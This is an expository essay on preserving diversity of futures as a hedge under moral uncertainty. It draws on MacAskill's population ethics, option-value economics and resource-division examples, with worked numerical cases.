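# Preserving Diversity of Futures as a Hedge Under Moral Uncertainty

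## What is the argument for keeping the future diverse?

The argument for keeping the future diverse starts from the premise that nobody knows what is ultimately valuable. Its proponents see this ignorance as a reason to prefer a future that contains many different things, or leaves many possibilities open, over one built around a single idea of the good. They treat variety as insurance, which may sacrifice some value if today's leading idea of the good is correct but limits the damage if that idea is mistaken. The reasoning draws on decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, and on the economics of irreversible choices. Much of the recent writing concerns very large choices, such as who gets to settle other star systems or what kinds of mind people create.

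Two possible futures contain the same number of beings. In the first, they all live the same kind of blissful life, copied as many times as the available matter and energy allow. In the second, they live in many different societies and have different kinds of mind. Some prove theorems, some raise children and some pray. All the lives in the second future are very good, though most are slightly less good than those in the first.

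William MacAskill makes almost exactly this comparison in *The Saturation View* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. He calls the two worlds Homogeneity and Variety. He finds Variety better, but most standard theories in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that ranks populations, favour Homogeneity. A small example shows why. Suppose three different people have welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100. Raising the first two to 100 makes the world better, because two people gain and nobody loses. If all that counts is how many people there are at each welfare level, this improved world is as good as a world of three identical copies of the person at 100. The world of three copies is therefore better than the original world. According to MacAskill, almost all prominent theories accept both steps.

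Nobody faces this choice with present technology, but a civilisation that could run minds on computers would. It could search for the design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, then copy it without limit. Some writers call this "tiling the universe with hedonium". The result might not contain whole lives. The essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* suggests that the most efficient way to produce pleasure could be to simulate a man at the moment his girlfriend accepts his proposal, and to repeat that moment without simulating the relationship that led up to it. The simulation might also leave out other people, since minds that interact take more computing power to simulate than minds that live alone.

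Someone could think the first future is probably the best available and still choose the second. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that pleasure is all that matters. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that something else matters too, in which case a universe of looped bliss may be close to worthless, and there may be nobody left who could change it.

### Uncertainty about what matters

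Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory, or which account of value, is correct. A person can be morally uncertain even when they know all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Similarly, a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax can still be unsure whether to adopt it if its members don't know how much the interests of future people weigh against those of people alive now.

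MacAskill and his co-authors argue against simply settling on the most convincing moral view because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident in general. As evidence of overconfidence, they cite psychological research in which subjects who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. That research used questions whose answers an experimenter can check. MacAskill and colleagues concede that nobody can check fundamental moral beliefs in the same way, so applying the finding to ethics is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one, and the point about disagreement doesn't depend on it.

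This kind of uncertainty can change what it is sensible to do. Jane, another of the book's characters, is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. Although she thinks animal welfare probably has no moral importance, she should take the risotto, since it is at least as good morally and might be better.

Jane loses nothing by being cautious. In a harder case, which the book adapts from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor called Susan has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. Drug A cures the first and kills a patient with the second; drug C does the reverse; drug B almost cures either. If a full cure is worth 100, a near-cure 95 and death 0, drugs A and C each have an expected value of 50 and drug B has 95, even though Susan can be certain that B is not the best drug for this patient. Drug B is a hedge, meaning a choice that gives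 up some value if one's best guess is right in order to lose less if it is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should handle uncertainty about morality the same way as Susan's uncertainty about a medical fact. The person who picks the second future is hedging in roughly the way Susan does.

### Variety as a means

A hedge has instrumental value, meaning it is good as a means to something else. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference, in slightly different terms, by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we go on to ask what is good about pleasure, at some point the only answer left is that it just is good, which means it has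 final value. Money and dental appointments come early in such a chain, and happiness usually comes at the end.

Variety can be valuable as a means to something else or for its own sake. One person eats a varied diet because no single food contains every nutrient, and another because a life of identical dinners seems poorer to them. A librarian might buy books on forty subjects because she doesn't know what next year's readers will ask for, even if she doesn't think forty subjects are better in themselves than ten.

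The hedging argument for keeping the future diverse differs from the more familiar objection to a world of pure pleasure, which the Encyclopedia traces to G. E. Moore. He thought it absurd to rank a world containing only pleasure above one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore was confident that those other things have value, but someone who hedges only has to think that they might.

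### Three things that people call diversity

"Diversity" is a loose word, and in discussions of the future it covers at least three things.

Openness is how many different futures people can still reach. A teenager with a good education and no career has a lot of it. This example comes from Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), in which MacAskill calls a society in a similar position a "viatopia." Realized variety is how many different things one future contains. Diversity of deciders means that many people with different values have a say in what happens.

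Openness, variety and diversity among decision-makers often go together, but each can exist without the other two. *How to Make the Future Better* includes a proposal to delay the settlement of space to keep options open. If a single world government whose citizens all shared one creed and way of life adopted that policy, openness would be high, because almost every star system would still be free for any use. But there would be hardly any variety, and no diversity among the people who decide.

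An immortal dictator could found ten thousand societies, each with its own customs and its own engineered kind of mind, and fix them all in place forever. This future would be extremely varied, but one person would have chosen everything in it and nobody could change any of it.

Or suppose that a hundred nations with deeply opposed values must agree on a plan for the galaxy. Each has a different favourite, but all rank the same compromise second, so they sign an irrevocable treaty that puts one standard form of life on every planet. A diverse group of deciders can therefore choose a future that is uniform and closed to change.

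Writers on the long-term future tend to recommend several of these at once. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in which he wants people to keep their options open as much as possible and, for that reason, also favours political experimentation and greater cultural diversity. Diversity plausibly helps keep options open, because a world of many cultures has more starting points from which to change direction. But this is an empirical claim, and it can fail, as it does with the dictator's ten thousand frozen societies.

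### The premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. We may be wrong about what is valuable.
2. We cannot undo some of the choices that shape the future.
3. Variety or openness lowers the cost of being wrong.
4. Therefore we have a reason to preserve variety or openness.

History gives the first premise some support. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that since the invention of agriculture most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that the wrongness of these arrangements often wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims. They also explain why errors about value could become more serious. On the three main philosophical accounts, wellbeing consists in good experiences, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship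 alongside pleasure. Which account is correct makes little difference at present, because money, health and education help people on all three. A civilisation that can design its own inhabitants could no longer rely on this overlap. It might fill the universe with blissful "happiness machines" that have no autonomy and never grow, and lose nearly everything of value if the list account is true. It might instead create rich lives full of striving and friendship, and waste most of its resources if only experience matters. Because the mistake can go either way, a general preference for human-looking futures doesn't protect against it.

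The second premise is needed because people would have much less use for insurance if they could try the first future for a century and then change their minds. The worry is lock-in, a state in which certain values, institutions or holders of power become effectively permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists a permanent world government and the division of resources beyond Earth among the events that could cause it. The likelihood of lock-in is open to dispute, and the argument weakens as that likelihood falls.

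The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which relies on either of two rather different mechanisms, openness or variety. Openness reduces the harm from an error only if somebody later notices the error and acts on it. Variety can help even if nobody ever finds out which account of value was right, because a future that contains both happiness machines and rich lives contains something valuable on either account.

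A varied future may not be as good a hedge as Drug B, which did almost as well as the right drug in both cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views. They give the example of distant star systems. On certain environmentalist views, people should leave most of the cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. On other views, every barren planet left alone could have supported flourishing lives. Settling half and preserving half would lose a great deal on either view. It would still be better than getting the whole thing wrong, which is enough for premise 3, but it would fall far short of 95 out of 100.

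This is why the conclusion speaks of *a* reason. Other reasons can outweigh it, and sometimes the price of diversity is safety. Forethought describes a world in which terrorists could use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, and so make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future without the government is worth 100, refusing it gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Refusal wins. Had the risk of extinction been 10 per cent, the figures would have been 90 and 95 and the government would have been the better choice. (The 5 per cent is a stipulation, and it lumps the loss of diversity together with the loss of freedom, so the case says little about what diversity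 alone is worth.)

Supporters of the argument develop premise 3 in several ways. Some argue that people who put off an irreversible choice can use whatever they learn about value in the meantime, a benefit economists call option value. Others recommend spreading resources over the uses that different moral theories rate highly, so that some resources go to what matters whichever theory is right. Variety may also protect against error more directly, because one society's mistake is then less likely to be repeated everywhere. People who can compare many ways of life may also come to better views about value, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values, as long as it doesn't give up too much to do so. Finally, diversity may help avoid lock-in. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William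 MacAskill*, uses that book's central metaphor to argue for keeping the molten glass fluid for later generations, who may disagree with us and will probably understand more.

This argument doesn't require believing that complexity or variety is good in itself. MacAskill does think variety is. In *The Saturation View* he considers whether his preference for a varied world might just be a hedge, and concludes that hedging explains only part of it. *The Reified Referent*, a reply to him, argues that a pattern that possibly nobody ever experiences cannot have value of its own, though it accepts that there may be good instrumental arguments for variety. Both sides could accept the three premises and the conclusion. A separate question is whether those premises favour a complex future or only one in which people have not yet committed themselves.

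A person who hedges doesn't have to think that all ways of life are equally good. Someone certain of that would have nothing to hedge against, because no choice among ways of life could be a mistake. The argument is for people who suspect that some futures are far better than others but don't trust themselves to say which. They can still rule out slavery and torture. Including these for the sake of diversity would add no protection against moral error, because no moral view that deserves much confidence would count their absence as a loss.

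## When is it better to wait than to act on the best guess?

Planners of a ring road around Paris had to decide whether to run it through public forests. Conventional cost-benefit analysis would replace the forests' uncertain future worth with an average and favour building if the total were positive. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the case to show that people who follow this method make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion that year, using the example of a redwood forest that its owners could preserve or log.

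The averaging method goes wrong because only one of the two choices can be reversed. People who leave a forest standing can still cut it down later, using whatever they have learned by then, but people who cut it down can't undo that if they later learn it was a mistake.

Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) sets out a two-period version of this choice. Suppose that developing a tract of land now brings a sure benefit of 10. In the next period, the developed land is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or, if the wild land turns out to have been precious, a loss of 80. Developing now is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20. An owner who waits, learns nothing and develops in the second period gets 50 − 40 = 10, so developing now looks better. But an owner who waits and learns the outcome before deciding will develop only in the good case, which makes waiting worth 50, more than the 20 from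 developing now. The quasi-option value is 50 − 10 = 40, the value of learning while the land is still undeveloped.

Quasi-option value is never negative, since nobody has to act on new information, but waiting isn't always right. If the sure benefit of developing now were 45, developing would be worth 55 and waiting still only 50. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher making the same point, that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

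Waiting has option value only if the choice is irreversible, it can be delayed, and relevant news could arrive in the meantime. *Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren 2025) illustrates these conditions with a prospective graduate student in philosophy. The university doesn't refund tuition fees, registration closes in two weeks, and in one week the government may announce a 20 per cent cut to the salaries of tenured philosophers. The student should wait, even if the degree looks worthwhile on today's expectations. If the university gave refunds, the student could enrol now and withdraw later. If registration closed today, there would be no time to wait. And if the announcement had nothing to do with philosophers, the student would have no reason to wait for it.

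Choices that lock in the future meet the irreversibility condition by definition. The requirement that waiting bring new information is harder to meet when the question is what has value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The example below shows how high the chance of resolving it must be for waiting to be better.

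### Waiting to find out which theory is true

Suppose people give theory A a probability of 0.6 and theory B a probability of 0.4. A future optimized for either theory is worth 100 if that theory is true and 0 if it is false. If they must choose now, they should optimize for A, which has an expected value of 60.

Now suppose they can wait. Waiting reduces the value of whatever they go on to achieve by 10 per cent, and *q* is the probability that they learn which theory is true before they choose and then act on it. If they do both, they build the right future, worth 100. If they fail at either, they build the future for A anyway, worth 60. The average is 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*, and the delay reduces this to 0.9(60 + 40*q*).

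At *q* = 0.5, waiting is worth 72, compared with 60 for acting on the best guess. At *q* = 0, waiting is worth only 54, because people lose value to the delay and learn nothing. The two options are equal at *q* = 1/6. For people this unsure, a one in six chance of learning the truth is therefore enough to justify giving up a tenth of the future's value.

The more confident someone is in their best guess, the higher the chance of learning which theory is right must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If they have confidence *p* in theory A and waiting loses a fraction *c* of the value at stake, the break-even chance of learning is *cp* / ((1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), which gives the following figures.

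| Confidence in theory A | Waiting costs 1% | Waiting costs 10% | Waiting costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 17% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 3% | 33% | 75% |
| 90% | 9% | 100% | never worth it |

If waiting loses 10 per cent of the outcome's value, someone who is 90 per cent sure of A only breaks even by waiting if it is certain to reveal the truth. If waiting loses only 1 per cent, the same person should wait even for a one in ten chance of learning the truth.

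The example assumes that people learn either everything or nothing. Evidence about ethics is more likely to be partial, and partial evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose people wait for the verdict of a long public inquiry, which is equally likely to be right whichever theory is true. If the verdict is right 60 per cent of the time, then hearing "B" only brings people to even odds, and they lose nothing by sticking with A. They have lost a tenth of the value by waiting for a verdict they could have ignored. If the verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, as much as an even chance of learning the truth outright. Waiting is better than acting now only if the verdict is right more than two-thirds of the time.

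The case for waiting also depends on how much evidence the 60 per cent rests on. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, represents an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, and each new observation adds a marble. An urn with 6 white and 4 black marbles represents the same confidence as one with 600 and 400, but three black marbles in a row would bring the white share of the first urn below one half, while the second would need 201. Bernanke proves that, other things equal, the investor with more marbles should commit more. Likewise, a person who is 60 per cent confident of theory A after an afternoon's thought has more reason to wait than someone equally confident after decades of study, if new arguments would move the first person further.

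People may also be able to wait again if they learn nothing during the first delay. If each round gives them a chance *q* of learning the truth and reduces the remaining value by 10 per cent, waiting until they learn it is worth 90*q* / (0.1 + 0.9*q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is about 82, compared with 72 for a single delay. The break-even point is still one in six, because after an uninformative round people face the same choice as before, with both options worth a tenth less.

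### Only bad news justifies delay

Bernanke proposed a rule while trying to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the loss from delay exceeds the chance that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. The rule gives the same answer in the waiting example. The loss from delay is 6, a tenth of 60. The chance that people discover they were wrong to favour A is 0.4*q*, and the discovery lets them build a future worth 90. They should wait if 0.4*q* × 90, or 36*q*, is more than 6, which is true when *q* is more than 1/6.

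Possible good news doesn't affect whether it is better to wait, because people who learn that A is true build what they would have built anyway. In the land example, raising the possible gain from 100 to 1,000 adds 450 to the value of developing now and 450 to the value of waiting, so waiting is still worth 30 more. Bernanke concludes that it can be right to delay an investment with a very large expected return and to make one with a small return immediately. Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle".

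Bernanke's rule holds for a given loss from delay, which matters when the stakes are very large. If waiting loses a fixed share of the future's value, then postponing a better future loses more. Suppose that theory A, if true, makes its best future worth 1,000 instead of 100. Delay then loses 60, while discovering that B is true can gain at most 36, so waiting is wrong even if it is certain to reveal which theory is true. People who favor a theory on which the stakes are enormous can therefore accept the rule and still refuse to wait, provided that delay loses a share of the value and that values on the two theories can be compared.

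Bernanke also notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest. A philosopher who thinks ethics is obscure and will remain so has no reason of this kind to keep the future open, but might still have reason to hedge.

### Two measures of the value of an option

Economists reached a similar idea by studying business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms usually can't recover what they have invested but can postpone investing. Such a firm is like the holder of a financial option, who has the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a set price. Exercising the option uses it up, so Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in their 1994 book that a firm should count the lost option as part of the cost of its investment.

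*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that the two traditions measure different things. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if people wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net benefit of waiting if people can learn. In the example with *q* = 0.5, waiting is worth 72 with the prospect of learning and 54 without it, so the quasi-option value is 72 − 54 = 18. The best immediate choice is worth 60, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 72 − 60 = 12.

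The distinction matters most when learning is unlikely. At *q* = 0.1, waiting is worth 57.6 and the quasi-option value is 3.6, which is positive, but it is still better to act now. Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero in this case, because nobody would take up the option to wait. The decision rules in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) follow from this difference. If Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive, it is better to wait. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to show that waiting is better. One has to add the value of being able to act later without having learned anything, and compare the sum with the gain from acting now. At *q* = 0.5, if never choosing any future is worth nothing, the quasi-option value of 18 plus the 54 from acting later without learning is 72, so waiting is better than acting now, which gains 60.

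Traeger shows that the two concepts coincide only in special cases, although Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, argued in 2000 that they were equivalent. Keeping options open always has quasi-option value, but it is not always worth what must be given up to do so.

Estimates of how much option value matters in practice are few and vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the price that respondents put on committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay. Both studies concern learning about ordinary environmental benefits, so neither is much help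 in estimating the value of waiting to learn more about moral theories.

### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that the prospect of learning makes it better to keep more options open, a result economists call the irreversibility effect. They proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Many choices about the future are matters of degree, and the result is less secure for them.

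Larry Epstein worked out a more general condition in 1980. People choose an amount *a* now, then receive news, then make a further choice. *j*(*a*, *p*) is the best expected result they can get if their beliefs after the news are *p*. Better information spreads those beliefs out, so that people who would have stayed near 60 per cent whatever they heard end up closer to 0 or 100. If a graph of the benefit of a little more *a* against those beliefs curves upwards, spreading the beliefs raises the average benefit, and people should choose more of *a* now. If the graph curves downwards, they should choose less. If it does both, the answer depends on the details of the case.

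The prospect of better information does not always favour flexibility. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, prove that for most payoff functions its effect has no consistent direction. The direction is predictable only if one can redescribe the later choice so that the best option depends on what people have learned and not on what they did earlier. Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule" because few payoff functions have this property.

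In the standard forest model, the owner can cut more trees later but can never replant, so going back is infinitely expensive and the prospect of better information always means less cutting today. Salanié and Treich replace this absolute barrier with costs that rise smoothly. The effect of learning then depends on how quickly the costs steepen, and for some cost curves the prospect of better information favours cutting more trees now. Lock-in of the future may also be a matter of degree. A constitution that later generations could amend, but only with great difficulty, is closer to Salanié and Treich's model than to the standard one.

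Their explanation of the reversal is that people who expect to know more later can reasonably choose options in which mistakes do more damage. Suppose a civilisation must choose now between two kinds of settlement. Forgiving settlements are worth 65 whichever theory is true and however their inhabitants later use them. Demanding settlements are worth 100 if their inhabitants later use them as the true theory favours, and nothing otherwise. With the usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and no prospect of learning which theory is true, the demanding settlements have an expected value of 60, so people should build the forgiving ones. But if the inhabitants will learn the truth with probability *q*, the expected value of the demanding settlements is 60 + 40*q*, which is more than 65 once *q* exceeds 1/8.

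The forgiving settlements are a hedge, much like the doctor's Drug B, because they are compromises that do fairly well on every theory. The more likely people are to discover what matters, the weaker the reason to accept such a compromise and the stronger the reason to delay an irreversible choice. Two parts of the case for keeping the future diverse can therefore conflict.

Someone might answer that the demanding settlements are the flexible ones, because what people do with them makes more difference. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the irreversibility effect in a similar way. Epstein had found that a firm expecting news about prices may want either more or less machinery, depending on how easily it can replace machines with workers, and took this as a counterexample. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the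 range of output the firm can reach, and on that measure the firm moves towards flexibility in both cases. This seems reasonable for a firm, but applied to the future, it means that the prospect of learning favours a wide range of possible results, from very bad to very good, which is different from a large number of futures that people can still reach.

Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in Epstein's savings problem, where a person divides wealth over three periods and learns after the first how well later investments will pay. Saving more at the start keeps more options open. But someone who strongly prefers to spend a similar amount in each period will save less if they expect to learn, because the information will make the later periods better anyway and spending more now evens things out. Narain and colleagues consider the case rather special, since economists usually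 just add up benefits over time. That is less reassuring in ethics, where many people would reject a plain sum because they think it matters how the generations fare relative to one another.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait may be irreversible too. In the waiting example, delay destroys 10 per cent of the value on either theory. Suppose instead that it destroys half the value on theory A, perhaps because on A it is important that as many happy lives as possible begin soon, and only a tenth on theory B. If people wait and learn nothing, they should then choose B, since 0.4 × 90 = 36 is more than 0.6 × 50 = 30. Waiting is worth 36 + 30*q*, where *q* is the chance of learning the truth, and *q* must be at least 80 per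 cent to justify waiting.

### When people can only learn by acting

In the cases so far, information arrives whether or not anyone commits to anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which the information comes from the development itself. For example, an oil company may have to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. When learning requires development, the prospect of learning is a reason to develop at least a little. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

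In the waiting example, if people could learn only by acting, simply waiting would be worth 54, less than the 60 from committing everything to theory A's future. They might do better with a trial, in which they permanently commit a share *s* of their resources to that future, hold back the rest, and have a chance *s* of learning the truth. The committed share is worth 60*s*, and the rest is worth 0.9(1 − *s*)(60 + 40*s*). The total is greatest, at just over 66, when they commit about 58 per cent. If a trial using 1 per cent of the resources revealed the whole truth, the total would be nearly 90. Fisher and Hanemann likewise stress that how much real development is justified depends on how quickly the information from further development tails off.

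In environmental decisions, people can arguably often learn what they need to know without acting first, because they usually discover the value of a wild plant through biological research, which doesn't require developing the land. It is less clear whether the same is true of moral questions. People can argue about philosophy without committing to anything, but if they can only appreciate some kinds of life by living them, they may have to set up those ways of life to learn whether they are good. They would then want trials that they can abandon, or small ones if they can't.

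### Not knowing what later people will value

Most of the economists above assume that value consists in satisfying preferences, and much of the uncertainty in their examples is about facts. Westeren extends option value to things that few people value today but future people may come to value. Following Susanne Burri's work on the option value of staying alive, Westeren reverses the investment framework. The investment is now the decision to let something disappear, such as a species, a landscape or a way of life. It pays off by saving the cost of preservation. Any discovery that the lost thing would have been worth having is bad news for this investment.

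Westeren describes three kinds of discovery that would count in favor of waiting. A threatened tree might prove useful because its sap improves batteries. Future people might have different tastes and love a landscape that we don't care for. Or they might discover that people today were wrong not to value something. Studies of the option value of biodiversity tend to focus on usefulness and preferences and to leave out buildings, places and customs. Westeren concludes that these studies recommend letting too much be lost.

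One of the thesis's examples is an unusual cliff that the sea will destroy unless somebody pays to protect it. Local people don't mind looking at it and children enjoy playing on it, but it has little other known value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that protecting it for another generation costs 8 more than these pleasures are worth. The next generation has a 1 per cent chance of finding a rare mineral in it, a 2 per cent chance of finding it beautiful, and a 2 per cent chance of discovering some other value, unrecognised today. Only one of these can happen, and each would make the cliff worth 300 after the costs of further protection. Somebody who considers only the mineral gets an option value of 3 and lets the cliff go. Counting all three gives 15, which exceeds the net cost of 8, so the cliff is worth protecting for now. The case for delay here depends on adding up several unlikely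 discoveries, and it would fail if the net cost were 20.

One objection is that people get used to what they have, so if the cliff goes, later generations will like something else and nobody will feel a loss. Westeren quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who imagined people walking contentedly on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing, and thought something horrible would have happened to them. Westeren replies that adaptation has limits. Under repressive regimes, some people go on valuing forbidden ways of life even when they suffer greatly for it, and people might react to the losses of climate change in the same way. But people under such regimes know what has been taken from them, and often remember it. People born centuries after a loss may have no idea there is anything to miss, so the comparison gives Westeren's reply only weak support.

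Westeren also replies that if adaptation made every loss harmless, we would have no good reason to preserve anything for later generations, which is hard to believe. This suggests that there is more to value than satisfied preferences. Anyone who agrees can argue that the cliff may have been valuable all along. If it was, losing it would still be a loss even if future people were content without it, since they would be content only because they failed to see what they lacked. Of Westeren's three possibilities, this one is closest to moral uncertainty. The other two are a useful mineral, which is a matter of fact, and a change of taste, which needn't mean that anybody was wrong. People who think value depends entirely on what somebody wants can't argue that the cliff was valuable all along, so for them its option value depends on the mineral and on the tastes of people who don't yet exist.

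## When does a mixed future beat one built for a single theory?

Suppose nobody will ever learn anything more about what is valuable, so people can gain nothing by waiting. They must now make a final division of all the resources they will ever have. As before, they have 60 per cent confidence in theory A and 40 per cent in theory B. They could create a single-theory future, in which they arrange everything to be as good as possible on theory A, or a plural future, in which some resources go to what is valuable on A and the rest to what is valuable on B.

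One way to compare these futures is by their expected choiceworthiness, the average of how good an option is on each theory, weighted by one's confidence in that theory. The examples below assign 1 to each theory's best future and 0 to a future containing nothing of value. This scale is a stipulation, and the answers would change if more were at stake on one theory than on the other. The examples also assume that what people build for one theory is neither good nor bad on the other.

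Moorhouse and MacAskill define the numbers in between using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 on a theory if, on that theory, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

### Three ways that value can grow with resources

On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value. If A and B are both linear, giving everything to A has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6. Dividing resources 60/40, to match people's confidence in each theory, gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Each 1 per cent of resources moved from A to B loses 0.006 and gains 0.004, so people should not move any. The split guarantees that the future contains something of value, but it lowers expected choiceworthiness.

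Now suppose that both theories have diminishing returns, with value growing as the square root of resources, so that a quarter of the resources produces half the value. Giving everything to A is still worth 0.6. The best division gives A about 69 per cent of the resources and is worth 0.72. If A is true, people lose 17 per cent of the value they could have had, and if B is true, they get 55 per cent of the value of the best future instead of nothing.

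Finally, suppose that on theory A, 1 per cent of the resources is enough for the best possible future, while on theory B, value is proportional to resources. If people give 1 per cent to A and the rest to B, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.996. A receives only 1 per cent, even though people find it more likely, because more resources would add no value on A.

| How value grows with resources | Everything to A | 60/40 split | Best division |
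|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, on both theories | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 (everything to A) |
| With the square root, on both theories | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 (69% to A) |
| A needs only 1%; in proportion on B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.996 (1% to A) |

Whether a mixture is better depends on how much the first unit of resources would add on B compared with the last unit on A. Uncertainty alone can't make it better, because people are equally uncertain in all three examples. With 60 per cent confidence in A and 40 per cent in B, the first unit on B has to be worth more than 1.5 times as much as the last unit on A. If returns diminish so slowly that the first galaxy is worth only 20 per cent more than the last, people should still give everything to A. At 90 per cent confidence in A, the first unit on B has to be worth more than nine times as much.

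Some theories may even have increasing returns. For example, someone might think that most of the value of an untouched cosmos depends on its being untouched everywhere. If value grew with the square of resources on both theories, the 60/40 split would be worth only 0.28.

### One galaxy for common sense

The example in which A needs only 1 per cent has a cosmic version. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many groups and cultures, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Many people would think this was about as good as a future could be, but total utilitarians, who measure a population's value by the sum of its welfare, would think it achieved only a tiny fraction of the value possible.

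Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, suggests that people with common-sense views could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians used every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so total utilitarians would give up about one galaxy in 20 billion.

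An uncertain person could choose the same division as a hedge, and very little uncertainty would justify it. If a theory needs 1 per cent of resources and the alternative is linear, providing that 1 per cent is worthwhile if one's confidence in the theory is above about 1 per cent. If the theory needs one galaxy out of 20 billion, confidence above about one in 20 billion is enough.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, makes a similar proposal for a world with "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. If they received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the outcome would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a total utilitarian. It might also be over 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, because the civilisation would be so rich. With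 confidence of 0.6 in the human perspective and 0.4 in total utilitarianism, the division has an expected value of about 0.94. Shulman and Bostrom offer it partly as a hedge against moral error. They think it would be hard to maintain, since the digital minds would outnumber and outpace the humans it protects.

Bostrom had already suggested a Milky Way preserve in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the rest of the accessible universe devoted to pleasure. He presented it as a compromise between human interests and a morality that might require maximizing pleasure everywhere, and pointed out that the loss would be a small fraction of the whole. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the fraction is irrelevant because the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even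 happier ones. If morality does require maximizing pleasure, choosing the preserve would be far worse than any wrong ever committed. Haggstrom compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive, though he admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

Haggstrom is right about what total utilitarianism implies. Whether the objection defeats the hedge depends on the scale used to compare value across the two theories. With confidence of 0.6 in common sense, the preserve is worth having unless the best utilitarian future matters more than 30 billion times as much as the best common-sense one. The ratio could easily be higher than that if each happy life counted equally on both theories.

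### How groups could trade their way to a division

So far, one uncertain decision-maker has been dividing the resources, but people who are each certain of a different view could reach the same division by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, while Paul donates a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the agreement makes the world better.

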